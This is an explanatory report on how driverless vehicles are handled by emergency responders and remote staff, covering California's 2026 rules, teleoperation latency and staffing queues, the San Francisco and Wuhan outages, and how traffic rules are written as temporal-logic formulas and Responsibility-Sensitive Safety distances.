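| Just under 2 minutes | With Waymo's staff on the line, the officer has switched off the ADS and driven the car into a nearby parking garage. |

Waymo says the episode lasted less than three minutes. The officer followed the steps in Waymo's training guide for emergency crews, so in the company's view the procedure worked.

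Police said the delay had no serious consequences, and a spokesperson for the local ambulance service said its crews were trained to deal with stopped or unresponsive driverless vehicles. Neither said whether the delay was acceptable, but Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, called the blocking of an ambulance "an unacceptable operational failure".

A police officer at the scene of a mass shooting spent about a minute and a half moving a Waymo car out of the road, but the ambulance crew had to look for another route. Waymo's remote staff could talk the officer through moving the car but did not move it themselves, and their 2 mph tool is meant for the edge of a fast road. Tesla's remote driving is better suited to a blocked street, if the operator can connect quickly and see a safe way out.

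The officer also needed a steering wheel. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Unless Tesla gives the police some other way to drive a Cybercab, an officer who finds one blocking the road will have to rely on its software, Tesla's remote staff or a tow truck to move it.

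### California's 2026 rules

In April 2026, California adopted rules that set deadlines for some of these steps. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced them on 28 April. The emergency response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

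The main deadlines in the adopted text are these:

| Event | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| An emergency official phones the dedicated line | Answer within 30 seconds |
| An official at the scene uses the vehicle's voice link | Connect them to remote staff within 30 seconds |
| An official declares an area off limits | Direct the fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes |
| A police officer issues a notice of noncompliance | Send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority |

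The person who answers calls must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle, so a call centre that only takes messages is not enough. The rules for remote assistants also require them to follow police commands during a traffic stop and keep the vehicle still until an officer directs them to move it.

There is no deadline for moving the vehicle. The officer in Austin was in the driver's seat about 30 seconds after scanning the code. A company could respond as fast in California and meet the 30-second requirement, but an ambulance could still have to wait while an officer worked out how to drive the car.

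The wording on what remote staff must be able to do is also loose. They must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, "or" move it as the official directs. Read literally, the ability to immobilise it would be enough, which doesn't help when the vehicle is already stationary and in the way. A separate requirement helps a little, because each company must publish a plan that tells emergency crews how to drive the vehicle out of the road or otherwise remove it safely. The plan must also explain how to switch off the ADS and confirm that it is off, because the car might otherwise drive away while someone is leaning into it.

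The DMV's announcement lists access to manual override systems among the requirements, but the adopted text requires a company to let police and firefighters use an override system only if the vehicle has one. A company can therefore put a robotaxi with no manual controls into service without adding any.

California's DMV rules require remote assistants for both trucks and taxis to have one power beyond giving advice. They must be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there. Aurora told Markey that its trucks act on a suggestion only when they can do so safely, so it may have to give its staff a firmer stop command before it runs driverless trucks in California.

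### Electronic exclusion zones

An emergency official can set an exclusion zone for every vehicle in a company's fleet at once. The official sends the company a message that identifies the area by address, intersection or coordinates. The company must then direct its vehicles to leave or avoid the area for as long as the official specifies. This duty covers vehicles that weigh less than 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) fully loaded, so it includes robotaxis but not heavy trucks.

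The two-minute limit applies only to sending that direction, and the adopted text sets no deadline for the last vehicle to leave the zone. The DMV's announcement sounds stricter, stating that any vehicle already inside "must exit" and that no others may enter. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department changed the definition of these zones after commenters objected that its draft went further than state law.

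An operator whose car gets stuck inside the zone might not be breaching the two-minute rule. This matters because a vehicle can receive the direction and still be unable to follow it. For example, a robotaxi stuck halfway through a U-turn, like the one in Austin, would probably stay stuck.

Zones are more useful for keeping other vehicles away. The Austin episode lasted less than three minutes, and an official would have needed part of that time to write and send a message. A two-minute delay matters less during a fire that burns all afternoon, when a zone could spare crews from dealing with one robotaxi after another. Cities have to arrange the service in advance because a company has 30 business days to set it up after an official asks.

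### Notices of noncompliance

Police have no driver to ticket when a driverless vehicle appears to break a traffic law. Since 1 July 2026, officers in California who see this happen have been able to issue the company a notice of noncompliance instead. The notice records the alleged violation, when and where it happened, and confirmation that the ADS was on. During a traffic stop, the officer leaves it in the vehicle with the registration and insurance papers.

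A notice alerts the DMV to the incident, and the DMV can then demand sensor data and video from the company. The notice does nothing to the vehicle at the time, and the DMV's section on notices sets no fine.

Companies must also report immobilised vehicles, monthly during driverless testing and quarterly once in commercial service. The reports must include how long the vehicle was stopped, how it left the lane and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. An incident like the one in Austin would therefore leave an official record in California even if nobody filmed it.

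If the DMV finds a problem, it can restrict the company's permit without suspending it. It can reduce the number of vehicles, the area they cover or the hours they run, and it can require the company to put a person back on board.

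## How long does remote help take, and how many vehicles can one person cover?

A remote agent usually answers within seconds. The data link takes a fraction of a second, and the agent takes most of the remaining time. The wait can become much longer when many vehicles need help at once, because a fleet has far fewer agents than vehicles. Waymo has about one agent on duty for every 43 vehicles.

### From trouble to response

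The delay in a remote assistance session includes the time spent noticing the need for help, waiting for a free agent, sending the video, understanding the scene, deciding, sending the answer, and checking and acting on it. Markey asked the seven companies how long a vehicle waits before a person begins to help, and how long the vehicle then takes to carry out an instruction. Most of the figures the companies gave him cover only the delay over the data link.

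Waymo came closest to answering in its letter to Markey, which says that on average "a matter of seconds" passes between a request and the delivery of advice, including transmission in both directions and the agent's thinking time. Motional records how long its agents take to connect and to resolve a request, but its letter gives no figures. Tesla did not answer the question in its letter. Interiano replied for Aurora that a truck's safety should not depend on the response at all, and that if nobody answers, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

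### How researchers measure the link

Engineers divide the total delay on the link, called end-to-end latency, into two parts. Camera-to-screen latency (also called "glass-to-glass") is the time between an event in front of the vehicle's camera and its appearance on the remote screen. Command-to-movement latency ("motion-to-motion") is the time between a remote driver moving a control and the vehicle responding.

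Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured both parts on a research car in Luxembourg. They fixed one gyroscope to the remote steering wheel and another to the car's wheel, and recorded when each began to turn. Turning the car's wheel also switched on a small light in front of the camera, and a sensor on the remote screen recorded when the light appeared there. GPS signals synchronised the clocks at the two ends.

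On a commercial 5G network, the median delay was 311 milliseconds from command to movement and 190 milliseconds from camera to screen. The median total was 498 milliseconds, compared with 516 on 4G.

The mobile network accounted for only about 25 of those 500 milliseconds. The steering system took about 270 and the camera about 120, although the researchers estimated these two figures by subtracting everything they could measure from the total. A faster steering motor would have helped this car much more than a faster network.

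Results also depend on when timing starts and stops. In earlier tests, described in *Motion-to-Motion Latency Measurement Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2025) used magnets on the steering wheels, which triggered a sensor as they passed it. This gave a median delay of 931 milliseconds for a parked car on 5G, three times the later figure. The researchers attributed the difference to how each method detects the start of a movement. In the earlier tests, the steering also responded about 160 milliseconds sooner when the car was rolling at 10 km/h, because moving tyres turn more easily. The newer figures, from a parked car, may therefore slightly overstate the delay for a moving one.

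### The companies' latency figures

These figures come from the report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo specified that its figures are medians. All the usual values are for one direction only.

| Company | Usual one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms (median) | Not reported |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms (median) | Not reported |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms (typical range) | 500 ms |
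| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not reported | Not reported |

The rows are hard to compare because the companies don't explain what they timed. In Luxembourg the camera alone took about 120 milliseconds, so a company that leaves the camera out will look much faster. A median also doesn't show how slow the slowest links are. Tesla's missing figure matters most because Tesla is the only one of the seven companies whose staff drive vehicles directly.

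In his report, Markey asks whether a slow connection misled the agent in the Austin school bus incident. That seems unlikely unless the connection was exceptionally bad. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's median delay for its US centres is 150 milliseconds, while a bus keeps its stop arms out for as long as children are boarding.

### Understanding a scene from a distance

Situational awareness is harder to gain through a video link than from the driver's seat. An agent on call joins in the middle of events and has to work out what the vehicle was trying to do, who else is moving and what has gone wrong. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this the "context-switch cost" in *FleetAgent*, and it recurs with every new vehicle.

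Mobile networks often lack the capacity for sharp video, so the vehicle sends compressed video with less detail. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which heavy compression slowed people's reactions. With milder compression, people felt they were doing worse even though their performance had not measurably dropped.

Trautmannsheimer and colleagues then tested poor video and delay together. Twenty-five people drove a simulated car remotely past hazards such as a rolling box, roadworks and pedestrians getting off a bus. Delay and low video quality each increased the drivers' workload and modestly affected their driving. With an extra 300 milliseconds of delay but reasonable video, drivers kept within 2 km/h of the speed they drove under the best conditions. With the same delay and poor video, the researchers could not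 establish that they did. Keeping the same speed can still be less safe if the driver can't see a hazard properly.

### What delay does to remote driving

Trautmannsheimer and colleagues also summarise a 2019 simulator experiment by Neumeier and colleagues. Markey's report cites this experiment as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Drivers steered between cones, parked and took a double bend with delays of 0, 150 or 300 milliseconds. They did not drive significantly worse with a 150-millisecond delay than with no delay. With a 300-millisecond delay, they drove clearly worse in the difficult tasks, especially steering between the cones, but often coped in simple or slow ones.

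So 300 milliseconds is not a fixed safety limit. Studies also count delay differently. In the Munich experiment, the equipment alone took 413 milliseconds, so the "best" condition, with no added delay, still had a delay of 413 milliseconds, and the "300 millisecond" condition had about 700.

In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) replaced the remote human driver with a program to isolate the effect of delay. The program detected lane markings in the video feed and steered a simulated car at about 30 km/h. They ran it 180 times, 30 under each of six conditions.

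| Delay added to the video | Total video delay (median) | Delay added to the commands | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 ms | None | 100% |
| 75 ms | 136 ms | None | 93% |
| 150 ms | 211 ms | None | 50% |
| 225 ms | 287 ms | None | 37% |
| 150 ms | about 211 ms | 75 ms | 30% |
| 225 ms | about 287 ms | 100 ms | 10% |

The car failed because the program was steering from out-of-date images. When the car drifted left, the drift had already grown by the time it appeared in the images. The program then steered right and kept steering right after the car had crossed back. Each correction was late and too large, so the car swung from side to side until it left the lane or hit something.

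Khalil and Kwon place the collapse between 150 and 225 milliseconds of added delay. Half the runs had already failed with 150 milliseconds added, when the total video delay was 211 milliseconds. A human driver might do better than this program by slowing down or anticipating the bend. The experiment still helps explain why a company would restrict remote driving to very low speeds, as Tesla does with its 10 mph limit.

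### Seconds of thought against milliseconds of transmission

Remote advice avoids this steering problem because the ADS steers by its own sensors. What matters is how much the scene changes before the answer arrives. Suppose a car is moving at 35 mph (15.6 metres per second), the link takes 150 milliseconds each way, and the answer takes five seconds in all:

15.6 m/s × 0.3 s = 4.7 m

15.6 m/s × 5 s = 78 m

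Delay on the link accounts for less than five of those 78 metres. Markey's office is right that overseas agents have slower connections. Moving the agent abroad, where Waymo's median delay is 250 milliseconds each way, would add about three metres if nothing else changed. An extra second of hesitation by the agent would add five times as much.

Many vehicles stop before requesting help, so a network delay makes them wait longer but doesn't affect how far they travel. Delay still matters when someone is driving a moving vehicle remotely or ordering it to stop, because the vehicle travels further before it responds. If the connection fails completely, Motional's cars move to a safe position or stay in one, and Nuro's vehicles also bring themselves to a safe state. That is sensible for one car in a dead spot, but if a whole city loses its mobile network, the same rule could stop every car in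 the fleet.

### The queue

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Whether that is enough depends on how often vehicles ask and how long each request keeps an agent busy:

agents busy = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60

Waymo doesn't publish the last two numbers. Suppose that all 3,000 vehicles are in service and each request takes one minute. Seventy agents can then answer 4,200 requests an hour.

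| Requests per vehicle per hour | Requests per hour | Agents needed | What happens with 70 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,500 | 25 | Almost no vehicle waits |
| 1.3 | 3,900 | 65 | The average wait is about five seconds |
| 4 | 12,000 | 200 | The backlog grows by 7,800 requests an hour |

The five-second figure comes from a standard queueing formula, which assumes requests arrive independently and their lengths vary around one minute. A large team can therefore work close to its limit with hardly any sign of trouble. Past 1.4 requests per vehicle per hour, requests arrive faster than the agents can answer them, and the queue keeps growing until demand falls. After an hour at four requests per vehicle, a new request would have 7,800 others ahead of it and would wait nearly two hours.

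One minute per request is probably too high an estimate for an ordinary day, since Waymo wrote in its letter that a typical interaction takes "only seconds". If each request took 20 seconds, the same team could handle 4.2 requests per vehicle per hour. But only some agents can take the harder requests, so those requests can queue while other agents are free.

Human Progress, a website that argues the world is getting better, takes the ratio of 70 remote workers to 3,000 cars as proof that Waymo's cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. That is too few workers to be secretly driving the cars, but the ratio doesn't show how often the cars ask for help. One short request per car every 20 minutes would fit the same ratio. The site also reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, but have since loosened the rule.

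Remote driving needs far more people, because a driver is occupied for the whole journey. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulated a fleet of remotely driven trucks and found that one operator for every two trucks would keep the average wait below 20 minutes. A freight company might accept that wait at a depot, but it would be too long for a truck stopped in a traffic lane.

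### When every vehicle asks at once

The simple formula works for unrelated requests, such as a blocked driveway in Phoenix and a burst water main in Austin, but an earthquake or a power cut gives hundreds of vehicles the same problem at once.

*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate by Goodall that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle were automated. The estimate assumes one five-minute request for every 397 hours of driving, a rate based on Waymo's 2018 test data from California. But in the emergency the paper considers, 147,000 vehicles would need help at the same time. Even if every operator were working, the last vehicles would wait more than half an hour.

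*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) calculates how many operators a driverless taxi fleet would need, when requests arrive in groups, so that requests outnumber operators only 0.1% of the time. Planning from average demand does not give that assurance. Waymo says in its letter that it plans staffing from request rates by city and time of day, and that staffing will change as better software reduces the number of requests. This is efficient on a normal day, but a smaller team leaves fewer people to help when something goes wrong across a city.

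### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests came in a "concentrated spike", the backlog delayed answers, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended the service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

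According to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, officials told a hearing in March 2026 that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled during a power cut, at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car by hand. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and Waymo cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Waymo's whole fleet was only about 3,000 cars in six cities two months later, so the 1,500 may count some cars more than once.

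Waymo's explanation fits the queue only if the requests came close together. If each of the 7,000 signals had led to a one-minute request, 70 agents could have handled them all in 100 minutes, which would be manageable if the requests were spread over the day. But if 1,500 stalled cars all sent requests within a few minutes, the last would wait about 20 minutes at one minute per request, and more than an hour at three. Waymo has not published the number of requests, and at the hearing it declined to disclose how long cars blocked the road or how many remote operators it has for its fleet.

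Waymo told the hearing that the surge also slowed its emergency hotline, and in one case city staff waited almost an hour for a response. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He seems right about the backlog, although the software's confirmation requests created it.

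Some of the cars were also blocking each other. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society points out that staff may have to move one robotaxi before another can leave. An agent who helps each car separately might not notice that the car behind it has to move first. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's account doesn't mention lost connections, so it is unclear how many cars couldn't reach an agent.

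### Wuhan, March 2026

A larger team would have shortened the queue in San Francisco, but it might not have helped much in Wuhan, where more than 100 Apollo Go driverless taxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on the evening of 31 March 2026.

Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. and went to the scene with transport officials and Apollo Go staff, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some cars had stopped in the middle lane of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides (The Next Web, *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*, 2026). Police reported no injuries, but Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* says that some passengers were stuck for hours and that videos seemed to show other vehicles hitting the stopped cars.

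The police confirmed the stoppage and blamed a "system failure". Reuters (2026) reported the next day that the cause was still under investigation, so it is unclear whether remote staff could still connect to the cars. If they couldn't, recovery depended on how fast people could get to each car. At 20 minutes per car, ten crews would take more than three hours to clear 100 cars.

China's government responded to the failure by suspending new licences for level 4 vehicles, which also affected Baidu's competitors, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

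### Ways to shorten the wait

Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that it had set up a triage system for operational problems. Triage means answering the most urgent requests first, so a car in front of an ambulance can get help sooner, although the queue is no shorter.

Software could do some of the sorting. In the system that Peng and colleagues propose, each vehicle sends about 40 kilobytes of data describing nearby objects and its own plan, instead of 25 megabytes of images. A language model summarises the scene for the operator and scores its urgency from 0 to 10. Because the model checks the vehicle's plan continuously, it might also detect when a vehicle needs help but has not requested it.

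The system took 4.4 seconds to respond on average, which is slow for a moving vehicle but short compared with the wait in a long queue. In 12% of test cases, its urgency score was unacceptable because it was either too low or more than two points too high. The researchers tested the system only on recorded data, so nobody knows yet whether it helps real operators.

Companies can reduce the number of requests by having their cars ask for confirmation less often. After the power cut, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. In the example above, cutting requests from four to one per vehicle per hour would do as much as hiring 150 agents. The risk is losing confirmations that catch real mistakes, although some introduce mistakes, as the Austin agent's did. A company could check its records for how often agents' answers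 improved on what the car would have done alone, and drop the questions where they rarely did.

Extra staff called in during a surge would take time to clear the backlog. At four requests per vehicle per hour, the team would need 130 more agents, for a total of 200, just to stop the backlog from growing. If they arrived an hour late, clearing the 7,800 waiting requests within the next hour would take another 130. The extra agents would need training beforehand and would have little to do on most days. Waymo did not tell the San Francisco hearing when it would increase its capacity.

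The last remedy is to let the vehicle act on its own when remote staff don't answer. It might cross a junction where the traffic lights are out as if it were a four-way stop, or at least leave the traffic lane and park. Aurora's trucks are supposed to pull off the freeway in that situation. This is the only one of the four remedies that works when the network is down, but it depends on software that can find a safe place to stop in a street full of stationary cars.

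Senator Edward J. Markey plans a bill that would set standards for latency between vehicles and remote staff, according to an announcement by his office. A limit on latency alone would have made little difference in San Francisco, where cars waited for an agent to become available. A limit on the time from request to answer, with a requirement to report the slowest cases, would also cover that wait.

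## How is a prohibited manoeuvre written so that software can check it?

Engineers write a prohibition as a statement that software can test as true or false at every moment of a drive. Deciding what the law's words mean in metres and seconds is usually harder than putting the statement into logic. At 72 km/h, a duty to keep a "safe distance" can mean 7 metres or 40, depending on the assumptions.

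Many planners have no rules written so that software can check them. They learn to drive from recordings of human drivers and pick up traffic rules only indirectly. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) tested standard planners in simulated situations where obeying a sign required a deliberate decision. The planners both obeyed the sign and reached their destination in only 2.9–9.0% of cases.

### From a legal sentence to a formula

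A driver must not pass a school bus that has stopped and is showing its stop signals. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) turn rules like this into formulas in four steps. They collect the relevant law, including court decisions, and restate it precisely in ordinary language so that lawyers can check it. They then define the facts that software must detect and combine those facts into a formula.

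For the second step, it helps to split the sentence into parts. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, have a language model do this with a list much like the following:

| Part | School bus rule |
|---|---|
| Agent | The self-driving car |
| Action | Driving past the bus |
| Modality (must, must not or may) | Must not |
| Condition | The bus has stopped and its signals are on |
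| Exceptions | A physical barrier separates the car from the bus, or a police officer waves the car on |
| Unstated facts | The bus may be facing either way |

The third step produces a list of propositions, which are statements that are either true or false at a given moment. This rule needs five: *bus*, *signals*, *barrier*, *officer* and *passing*. Each needs a definition based on something the car can measure. "Passing" could mean that the car is moving while its front bumper is level with any part of the bus. Even "standing still" needs a definition. Maierhofer and colleagues' motorway rules define it as a speed within 0.01 metres per second of zero.

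The last step gives this formula:

G ((bus ∧ signals ∧ ¬barrier ∧ ¬officer) → ¬passing)

It is written in temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with extra operators for time.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ¬ | Not |
| ∧ | And |
| ∨ | Or |
| → | If the left side is true, the right side must be true |
| G | Always: at every moment from now on |
| F | Eventually: now or at some later moment |
| U | Until: the left side stays true until the right side becomes true |

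In English, the formula means that the car never passes a stopped school bus that is showing its signals, unless a barrier separates them or an officer is waving the car on.

The car must also remain stopped. Once it has stopped for the bus, this must hold:

stopped U (¬signals ∨ officer)

The car stays where it is until the signals go off or an officer waves it on.

The first formula is still too strict. If the signals come on when the car is already halfway past the bus, the car immediately breaks the rule and could not have avoided it. Yellow traffic lights raise the same problem. The rule in Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff's *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022) forbids crossing on yellow only if the car could have stopped by braking at 4 m/s² or less. The school bus rule needs a similar condition.

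The remote agent's wrong answer in Austin would make *signals* false, and the formula would then allow the car to pass.

### Deadlines and broken rules

Laws that require a driver to act promptly can be harder to express. Virginia drivers must pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit". In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) used language models to translate this law into a formula. Whenever an emergency vehicle approaches with its lights and siren on, and no officer is directing traffic, the formula requires the car to eventually (F) be stopped at the edge of the road. The car must then stay there until (U) the emergency vehicle has passed or an officer directs traffic.

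The formula handles the exception well, but F sets no deadline, so a car that ignored an ambulance and parked at the kerb ten minutes later would still satisfy the formula.

Metric temporal logic sets time limits by attaching an interval to an operator, so that F[0, 10] can mean "within ten seconds", though someone still has to choose the limit. In Maierhofer and colleagues' motorway rules, a self-driving car has three seconds to restore a safe distance after another car cuts in.

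Software can use a formula that begins with G ("always") to detect that a car has crossed a solid line, but the formula doesn't specify what the car ought to do next. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, point out that "always" and "ought" follow different logics. If something is always true, it is true now, but a driver may not do what they ought to. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore use a deontic logic, which has a separate operator for obligation.

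### Rules stored in the map

Many prohibitions depend on the place, so the car can look them up in its map. Lippert, Glatzki and Winner (2022), in *Behavior-Semantic Scenery Description (BSSD) of Road Networks for Automated Driving*, divide roads into sections within which the rules stay the same. Each section has four entries:

| Entry | What it records |
|---|---|
| Speed | The maximum, and any minimum, with conditions such as times of day |
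| Boundary | Whether crossing each edge is allowed, allowed under a condition, prohibited or physically impossible |
| Reservation | Which road users have priority in the section |
| Overtaking | Whether the car may overtake there |

If the centre line is solid, crossing the left edge of the section is "prohibited". A new section begins where the line becomes dashed. The planner can apply area limits in a similar way, by excluding roads that are outside the operational design domain or inside an emergency exclusion zone.

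A planner can also treat rules as obstacles. *Overview of Tools Supporting Planning for Automated Driving* (Tong, Ajanovic and Stettinger, 2020) describes systems that represent speed limits, red lights and bans on changing lanes as shapes in a three-dimensional space. The planned path must then avoid a red light much as it avoids a parked car.

The map cannot supply every limit. In Maierhofer and colleagues' motorway rules, a vehicle must obey the lowest of four speed limits: the limit on the signs, the limit for its type of vehicle (such as 80 km/h for a truck), the highest speed at which it can stop within the distance it can see, and the highest speed from which it can slow down gently for a lower limit ahead. Lippert and colleagues deliberately leave visibility and weather out of their map. The map describes only fixed surroundings, so it also omits a school bus that has just stopped.

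In *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Bozga and Sifakis (2022) combine a map with a central program that gives each vehicle a stretch of free road. Traffic rules limit how far that stretch can extend. They prove that the vehicles won't collide or break the rules as long as each can stay within its own stretch. The proof requires the program to coordinate all the vehicles, so it doesn't cover a street shared with human drivers.

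### The minimum distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is a set of mathematical rules for avoiding collisions that researchers at Mobileye and Intel introduced. One of them sets the minimum gap to the car in front. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains the formula, which in simplified notation is:

d = max(0, v_r t + a t²/2 + (v_r + a t)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max))

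| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| d | Minimum gap between the cars |
| v_r | Speed of the rear car, which is the self-driving one |
| v_f | Speed of the front car |
| t | Response time: the longest the rear car may take to begin braking |
| a | The rear car's greatest possible acceleration during the response time |
| b_min | How hard the rear car then brakes, which Hasuo defines as its hardest comfortable braking |
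| b_max | The hardest the front car might brake |

The formula assumes a worst case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and only then brakes. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops. Subtracting the last term, the front car's stopping distance, gives the required gap. If the result is negative, "max" replaces it with zero.

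Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with t = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s²:

Response time: 20 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5²/2 = 10.25 m

Rear car's braking: (20 + 2 × 0.5)²/(2 × 4) = 55.1 m

Front car's braking: 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m

d = 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m

At that speed, 40.4 metres is about two seconds of driving. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

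| Assumptions, with both cars at 20 m/s | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| As above | 40.4 m |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 22.0 m |
| The front car might brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 45.4 m |
| The response time is 1 second | 56.5 m |
| Slippery road: both cars brake half as hard | 70.5 m |
| Maierhofer and colleagues' motorway values | 7.0 m |

The last row comes from a similar formula without the acceleration term. It assumes a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 10 m/s² for the rear car and 10.5 m/s² for the front one. Both are emergency braking rates and would be uncomfortable for passengers. A developer can shorten the gap by assuming that its own car brakes harder, so the formula means little until the developer publishes the values it used.

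Hasuo also presents a proof that a car that has this gap and responds as the formula assumes will not hit the car in front. The distance between the cars is smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops, so only those two moments need checking. The proof covers two cars in a single lane. Other situations, such as crossings, need their own rules and proofs.

### Assumptions about other road users

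The proof fails if the front car stops more abruptly than b_max allows. Hasuo's example is a car that a comet hits. A more ordinary problem is a self-driving car with vehicles on every side, which cannot escape if they all move towards it. RSS therefore assumes that other drivers also follow its five principles:

- Don't hit the car in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on the right of way when another driver fails to give it.
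- Take care where visibility is poor.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

IEEE 2846, an engineering standard published in 2022, covers assumptions of this kind. Hasuo singles it out among the standards efforts where people have advocated RSS. The standard lists the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users that a safety model must take into account, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. It doesn't prescribe the numbers, so two companies can comply with it and still keep very different following distances.

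Maierhofer and colleagues' motorway rules turn the German duty to keep a safe distance into a formula very similar to that of RSS. Their paper on intersections criticises RSS for having no basis in national law. RSS did not originate in national law, but the similarity between the formulas makes this a weak reason to reject its mathematics.

A more serious objection is that a car can avoid blame without avoiding harm. Hasuo writes that a vehicle is not responsible for an accident as long as it respects the principles, and accepts that RSS won't eliminate accidents. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated part of RSS into their logic of obligations and found that this part allows a car to facilitate an accident. The fifth principle partly answers the objection, since it requires a car to prevent any crash it safely can. But the principle is informal, and engineers still have to work out what it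 means in each situation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call for RSS to be refined.

Long gaps might also slow traffic or encourage other drivers to cut in. Maierhofer and colleagues argue that automated cars react faster than people, so they can obey the rules and still fit in with the traffic. In the example above, cutting the response time from 1 second to 0.5 shortens the gap by 16 metres, but a car that plans to brake gently still needs a long gap.

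### How often human drivers break the formal rules

Maierhofer and colleagues wrote nine rules for German motorways, and tested eight of them on more than 2,500 vehicles, using drone recordings. No vehicle broke the rules on stopping, on reversing and U-turns, or on leaving a lane free for emergency vehicles, because those situations never came up. The other results were:

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
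|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.9% |
| Don't brake sharply without reason | 94.9% |
| Don't drive faster than traffic to the left, with exceptions | 99.2% |
| Don't hold up traffic | 99.8% |
| All eight rules | 36.6% |

The speeding drivers were mostly not the ones who followed too closely, which helps explain why just 36.6% of all drivers broke none of the rules. Each recording lasts only a few seconds, so this share would probably be even lower over a whole journey.

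The low figure for safe distance is surprising, because the rule requires only about 13 metres between two cars that are both doing 120 km/h. But the required gap grows quickly when the rear car is faster, reaching more than 50 metres for a car at 130 km/h behind a truck at 80 km/h. Many of the violations may therefore come from fast cars closing in on slower vehicles.

Maierhofer and colleagues' later paper has five rules for intersections, covering stop signs, traffic lights, priority signs, left turns, and the German rule that traffic from the right goes first. About 90% of recorded vehicles counted as obeying the stop sign rule, but this includes vehicles that never passed a stop sign, because a formula with → is true whenever its left side is false. Most of the recorded vehicles never passed one, so at least a fifth of those that did must have broken the rule, typically by rolling through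 slowly or stopping past the line.

The researchers' definition of stopping is also strict. They chose to require that a car stand still for three seconds within a metre of the line. A driver who stopped for two seconds would break the formal rule, though few police officers would object. The percentages therefore depend on how the rules were defined as well as on how people drove. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), which covers German dual carriageways, also found that people break formal rules to varying degrees, and used real driving data to refine its definitions.

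### Translating whole traffic codes

Nine motorway rules and five intersection rules are a small part of German traffic law. In a larger project, reported in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), a vehicle manufacturer, a law firm and a software company formalised 111 rules for motorway driving. They implemented some of these rules and tested them in simulated traffic.

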